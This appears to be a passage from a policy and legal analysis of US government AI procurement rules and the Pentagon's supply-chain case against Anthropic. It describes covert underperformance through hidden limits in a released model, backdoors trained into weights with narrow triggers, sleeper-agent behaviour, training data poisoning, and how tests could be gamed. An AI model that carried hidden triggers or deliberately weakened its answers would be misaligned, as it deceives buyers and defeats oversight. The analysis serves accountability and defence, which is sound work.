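The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) warned in its comments on the March draft that burdensome terms could drive companies out of the government market and leave agencies less secure. It also criticised GSA's plan to insert the clause in every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" as too broad. GSA limited the June draft to language models that process government data. The final version excluded most internal use by contractors but expressly included document and productivity tools with AI features.

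Several groups objected to the supply-chain terms. BSA, a software trade association, complained that contractors could not "flow up" requirements to model developers. PSC (2026), an association of government service contractors, called the duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable and asked for a phased timetable. Nvidia, which makes chips and publishes open-weight models, wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely adopted Nvidia's approach, but it let contracting officers use the final clause as soon as the memorandum appeared, rather than after a long transition.

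BSA had a fair point about small integrators, but the government has more power than any contractor to make developers answer. GSA could have kept a short list of questions for developers, such as whether they had searched their training data for poisoned documents, and let contractors report any refusal. Agencies would then at least have known which developers declined to answer.

The ban on foreign AI changed even more. In March, GSA prohibited any component that a foreign company had made, developed or controlled. Taken literally, this could have excluded an American product that used a small open-source tool written in Germany. The June draft required contractors to favour models under American control and allowed incidental foreign components if they introduced no security or foreign-control risk. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026)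 reported that large technology companies still worried about losing open-source AI. The final exceptions for fully open models and open-source components partly addressed this concern.

Critics also attacked the unbiased AI principles, which GSA had made stricter in June by removing the words "commercial efforts". In the final text, GSA asked for reasonable efforts and removed the ban on partisan judgments. Palantir had wanted GSA to withdraw the entire rule, but GSA did not do so.

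Will reported that Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to the principles with "Hallelujah". She thought the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was. Others worried about the terms that remained. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, although the government may still test models for it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final wording still gave officials a little room to coerce a vendor.

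That last concern is relevant to a hidden loyalty to the buyer's own officials. If an official told a vendor that its model criticises the president too often and threatened to stop using it, the vendor could adjust the model without the public knowing. Under the March draft, the vendor could have pointed to a contract term that forbade it to encode partisan judgments. The executive order still contains that principle, but a vendor under pressure would be better off if its own contract did too. GSA could restore a narrower ban that covers undisclosed judgments and also applies to requests from the government.

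The March draft would also have barred a model from refusing requests because of its vendor's own policies, an issue then central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. GSA dropped this term in June. It would not have prevented hidden limits like those in Claude Fable 5, because a deliberately weak answer is not a refusal.

### The 2026 defence authorisation act

Congress set separate requirements for the Department of Defense in the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, signed on 18 December 2025. Four of the act's sections concern the models the department uses or buys.

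| Section | What the department must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Adopt a policy on AI security that covers threats such as tampering with models | 16 June 2026 |
| 1513 | Develop a security framework for AI suppliers and update Congress on its progress | Update by 16 June 2026 |
| 1532 | Remove AI made by DeepSeek and its backer High Flyer from its systems | 17 January 2026 |
| 1533 | Set up a team to assess AI models | 1 June 2026 |
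| 1533 | Develop a common framework for those assessments | 1 June 2027 |
| 1533 | Assess its major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |

On this timetable, the ban, the security policy and the assessment team should all have been in place by mid-June 2026. The common framework for assessments is not due until a year later. Section 1513 will affect suppliers mainly once the department writes its framework into acquisition rules and contracts.

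Section 1513 is the most relevant to hidden behaviour because it covers insiders, tampering and poisoned training data, whereas GSA's March draft mentioned insiders only as a threat to government data. But a framework of this kind, like CISA's attestation form, sets security practices, so the department would also need a promise about the model itself, or at least about the checks the supplier had run.

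Section 1532 also bars contractors from using the prohibited AI in their work for the department. Like Australia's ban, this prohibition depends on contractors finding out which models their tools contain. It does not automatically cover every Chinese developer, so an undisclosed model from a developer outside the ban could remain in use.

The assessments under section 1533 could eventually help other buyers. If the department tests a widely used model for backdoors and publishes its methods, a city could ask vendors to run the same tests. The department will have good reason to keep some details of its methods secret, since a vendor or attacker could use them to train a model to pass. It could publish the general method and withhold the test questions, as GSA does with its benchmarks.

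### Outside auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

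Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. A company may therefore have to agree on an auditor's fee and access before anyone knows exactly what the auditor should check. A sensible first contract would be short, or would let the auditor ask for more time and access once the standards are published.

A buyer could still learn something useful from an audit of internal controls, such as whether one executive can change a model's training data without a second person's approval. Like the security audits whose reports OpenAI offers customers, such an audit would not necessarily include a search for backdoors. The company might also want to redact the most informative evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's November assessment.

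The commitments do not replace a buyer's own contract. An agency that orders from one of the six companies could require the company to provide the auditor's full report under a confidentiality agreement, state what the auditor was not allowed to examine, and report any hidden behaviour the auditor finds. An agency that buys through a reseller should ask for the same report, because the reseller has probably made no such commitment.

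## The Pentagon's supply-chain case against Anthropic, 2026

A government can also refuse a model because it suspects that the maker might tamper with it. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, refused Anthropic's model, Claude, for this reason. Two federal courts then considered what evidence such a suspicion needs and reached opposite results under different statutes. Neither court had to decide whether Claude contained hidden behaviour.

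### Two definitions of supply-chain risk

Congress passed the older statute, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage a national-security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise undermine it, to spy on it or make it work badly. The risk of a hostile supplier planting a backdoor would clearly fit. The Secretary of Defense can exclude a risky supplier from contracts for such systems, but must first determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain this to Congress.

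The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its list of acts is longer and ends with "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" (quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026, by CCIA, a trade association of computer and communications companies). An excluded supplier has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the decision (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026).

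| | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Acts covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Court that heard Anthropic's case | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
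| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The department won on 25 September |

### The dispute over military uses

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security customers, since March 2025. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably, and that surveillance law did not yet account for AI.

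On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that this order had no statutory basis. The department issued the formal determination under both statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic challenged it in both courts on 9 March.

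### The department's fear and Anthropic's sworn reply

The department's case consisted of a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the department would then depend on a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors".

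Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied in a sworn declaration that once Anthropic delivers a model to the department or one of its contractors, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see the department's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot patch a delivered model like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement, which the department and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'".

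The government offered no evidence against any of this, and changed its argument. On 17 March Michael still thought it reasonably likely that Anthropic would interfere "before or during a military operation". A week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions in his second declaration. By the summer the government's lawyers described the threat as "model poisoning" and said that access to running models was not the department's "true concern".

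### What the declaration covers

Ramasamy's statement answers the fear of outside access to a running system well, and this access is what Anthropic means by a "back door". It hardly addresses the fear of a backdoor in the model's weights, which is a behaviour the model already has and which works without any connection to the developer.

A developer could train a model to give slightly wrong coordinates whenever a document mentions a certain port, deliver it, lose all access to it, and still truthfully swear to everything Ramasamy swore. The model would be static, as Ramasamy described, because only its input would change, not its weights. The sleeper-agent models of 2024 began writing vulnerable code without any signal from their makers.

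| Possible interference | Does the declaration rule it out? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic switches off a delivered model | Yes |
| Anthropic edits its weights or reads the prompts | Yes |
| Someone at Anthropic trains in a trigger before delivery | No, though the department's tests might find it |
| An outsider poisons the training data | No |
| The model refuses some tasks because of its normal training | No |
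| The next version behaves differently | No, but the department decides whether to install it |

The third row depends almost entirely on the tests. Testers give each new model prompts that resemble its real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. This should expose a model that refuses whole categories of work, but it would probably miss a narrow trigger, for the same reasons that 10,000 clean coding tasks do not rule one out. The San Francisco court recorded that the government had presented no evidence that the tests were inadequate. Published research could have supplied some, so the finding reflects what the department's lawyers presented more than what testing can do.

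The department's second fear became more plausible after March. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits. These applied to a commercial model, and Anthropic disclosed them in the system card and soon dropped them. But they showed that the company could covertly degrade a model for policy reasons and had once thought this justified.

A declaration meant to address "model poisoning" would have to be about training. The person responsible for training each version could swear that nobody acting for Anthropic had trained it to refuse, weaken or alter its work for the department, except as listed in an attached schedule. The company could honestly make this statement, as it could a warranty about its own acts, but an employee acting alone might make it false without the signer knowing.

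### The San Francisco ruling

In her 27 August order, Judge Rita Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. She read the statute as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The department needed an "articulable basis" for suspecting that a supplier would commit sabotage before labelling it a risk, and the record contained none.

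The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Lin observed that many of the department's technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. If that ability were enough, the department could exclude almost any of them. That left the department's claim that it could not trust Anthropic, which rested mainly on the company's public criticism. The memo also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. The company had taken no action to stop that use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that Anthropic did not object to it.

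Openly refusing a contract term is also weak evidence of a plan to sabotage, because a company that meant to interfere secretly would do better to sign and say nothing. The government came close to admitting this when it argued that, whatever the contract said, Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". Lin concluded that accepting the department's terms would not have spared the company.

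The government's conduct did not suggest that it much feared a poisoned model. On 4 March, the day after the determination, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, officials were discussing how agencies could use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that, according to the Justice Department, the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national-security system. A coding model with a hidden tendency to leave flaws would do its damage through exactly this kind of use.

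Lin found procedural faults too. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth told Congress that no less intrusive measures were available, but he did not discuss any. Lin also held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a hearing beforehand.

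The department remained free to buy from someone else. A well-hidden backdoor produces no evidence until someone supplies the trigger, so a buyer who had to prove sabotage before leaving a supplier would often be unable to leave. It seems right to require less proof when a buyer merely declines a product than when a government publicly names a company as a danger to national security.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

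On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the department, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. According to CCIA, they took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", which requires neither a bad motive nor secrecy. They wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

On this reading, the department needed much less evidence. It had to show that Anthropic could train Claude not to do something the department wanted, and Anthropic did not deny that it trains its models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the court observed that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The majority answered the point about back doors in the same way, reasoning that Anthropic sets Claude's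 behaviour anew in each version and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

That is a fair description of the buyer's problem. The department can test a new version and decline it, but it cannot stay on an old one for ever while other armies upgrade. As a test of supplier risk, though, it would count almost every supplier as risky, since every developer trains its models and decides what they will refuse. Rao had called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but the same is true of any model the department might buy instead.

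The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. But the courts disagreed about free speech. Lin found direct evidence that Anthropic's public statements had motivated the government, while the D.C. Circuit found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from surrounding words such as "sabotage" and so covers only intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. She wrote that Congress had not meant to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). The majority can reply that Congress already had the 2010 wording and chose broader terms in 2018, including "any person" in place of "an adversary".

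Henderson's reading has better consequences for hidden behaviour because it reserves the penalty for suppliers who deceive the buyer. Under the majority's reading, disclosure is no defence and may even hurt the vendor, since listing every trained-in refusal in a disclosure schedule would give the department evidence for excluding it. A vendor that kept quiet would be safe until somebody noticed the refusals, so buyers who want candid schedules have reason to worry about the majority's reading.

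### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Anthropic also complains that the department replaced its original reason with a new one about changes made before each version's deployment.

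On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands, but the San Francisco court has set aside the designation under section 3252.

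### The department's supporters and the trade associations

The only outside brief supporting the department in the D.C. Circuit came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed with Lin that the words "national security" cannot end judicial review, but thought the San Francisco ruling gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

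This argument does not depend on any suspicion of sabotage, which makes it stronger than the one in Michael's memo. A commander who plans around a tool needs to know that it will work, and a disclosed refusal can be as disruptive mid-operation as a hidden one. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to treat the company as a security threat. The department replied that ordinary purchasing decisions would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor, but Lin pointed out that the memo had not mentioned this concern and that existing rules seemed able to address it.

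Four technology trade associations, including CCIA, supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. CCIA argues that the majority turned a protection against malicious foreign espionage into a way of coercing suppliers, and that contractors can no longer tell which licence terms will count as a risk. CCIA's members have an obvious interest, since they sell to the government and would like to set their own terms. CCIA also plays down the fact that the 2018 law is not limited to foreigners. Still, its complaint about uncertainty is hard to dismiss. In a brief that Lin quotes, associations of government contractors described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". A contractor that had built Claude into its product had broken no promise and had no way to check whether the department's suspicion was true.

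### An evaluator that answers to Congress

The department said it feared that a company would shape a model against the government's wishes. The Foundation for American Innovation, which also filed a brief for Anthropic, has raised the opposite concern, that a government that audits models can press their makers to shape them in its officials' favour, and that the same officials then decide whether the models pass.

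The foundation says that, besides contracts, the executive branch can put pressure on companies through export licences for chips, enforcement of competition law and decisions about which products are secure enough for agencies to buy. As a precedent, it cites the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts about the pandemic. Lower courts thought this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing. An official may not need to ask, since companies that depend on a regulator learn to guess what it wants.

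The department openly asked Anthropic to remove two restrictions, and nothing in the San Francisco order suggests that it asked for a hidden behaviour. The public learned of the request because Anthropic refused it. A more compliant company might have made a change quietly. Henderson warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label, and that threat would be equally effective if the request were never announced.

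The foundation therefore wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch's control. It could be part of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, or a similarly independent new body. It would have legal authority to test both the models agencies use and the ordinary commercial versions for loyalty to any official over the law, and to report to Congress, publicly where possible. Until then, the foundation says, independent researchers can start with commercial models, which congressional offices already use. It expects some developers to welcome this, because a company pressured to tamper with a model could answer that an auditor would detect it.

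That last claim is too confident, given how often auditors miss narrow loyalties. A developer could truthfully say only that tampering might be detected, which is a weaker excuse to give a powerful official. The evaluator would need the weights and training records to have a fair chance of detecting tampering, and the proposal doesn't specify how much access it would get. Federal contracts have long let GAO examine a contractor's records of a transaction, but that right hardly extends to the contents of a model. Testing the public Claude would reveal little about Claude Gov, which runs on classified systems under different safeguards. The evaluator would need cleared staff, and the intelligence agencies have a history of resisting GAO's audits.

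GAO could not order an agency to stop using a model either. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that GAO's head cannot exercise executive power, because Congress can remove that official. An agency could therefore keep using a model even after a GAO evaluator published an alarming report about it.

If the auditor moved to Congress, Congress would face some of the same temptation. The foundation points out that the access needed to check a model can also be used to influence it, and members of Congress have their own views on how a model should discuss them. A majority party could use GAO's budget to put pressure on it. People would also disagree about what loyalty to the law requires. Anthropic kept its restriction on surveillance because it thought the law permitted too much, so examiners might disagree about whether a model that declined such work was principled or disloyal.

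Splitting the work would reduce these risks. GAO could choose the models and publish the methods, an outside laboratory could run the tests, and neither would be allowed to tell a developer what answers it preferred. As a much smaller first step, Congress could require vendors to log every request from a government official to change how a model behaves, and to send the log to GAO. The log would miss informal hints and changes a company made by guessing what officials wanted. But a vendor that left out a formal request would be making a false statement to the government, and any employee who had seen the request could prove it.
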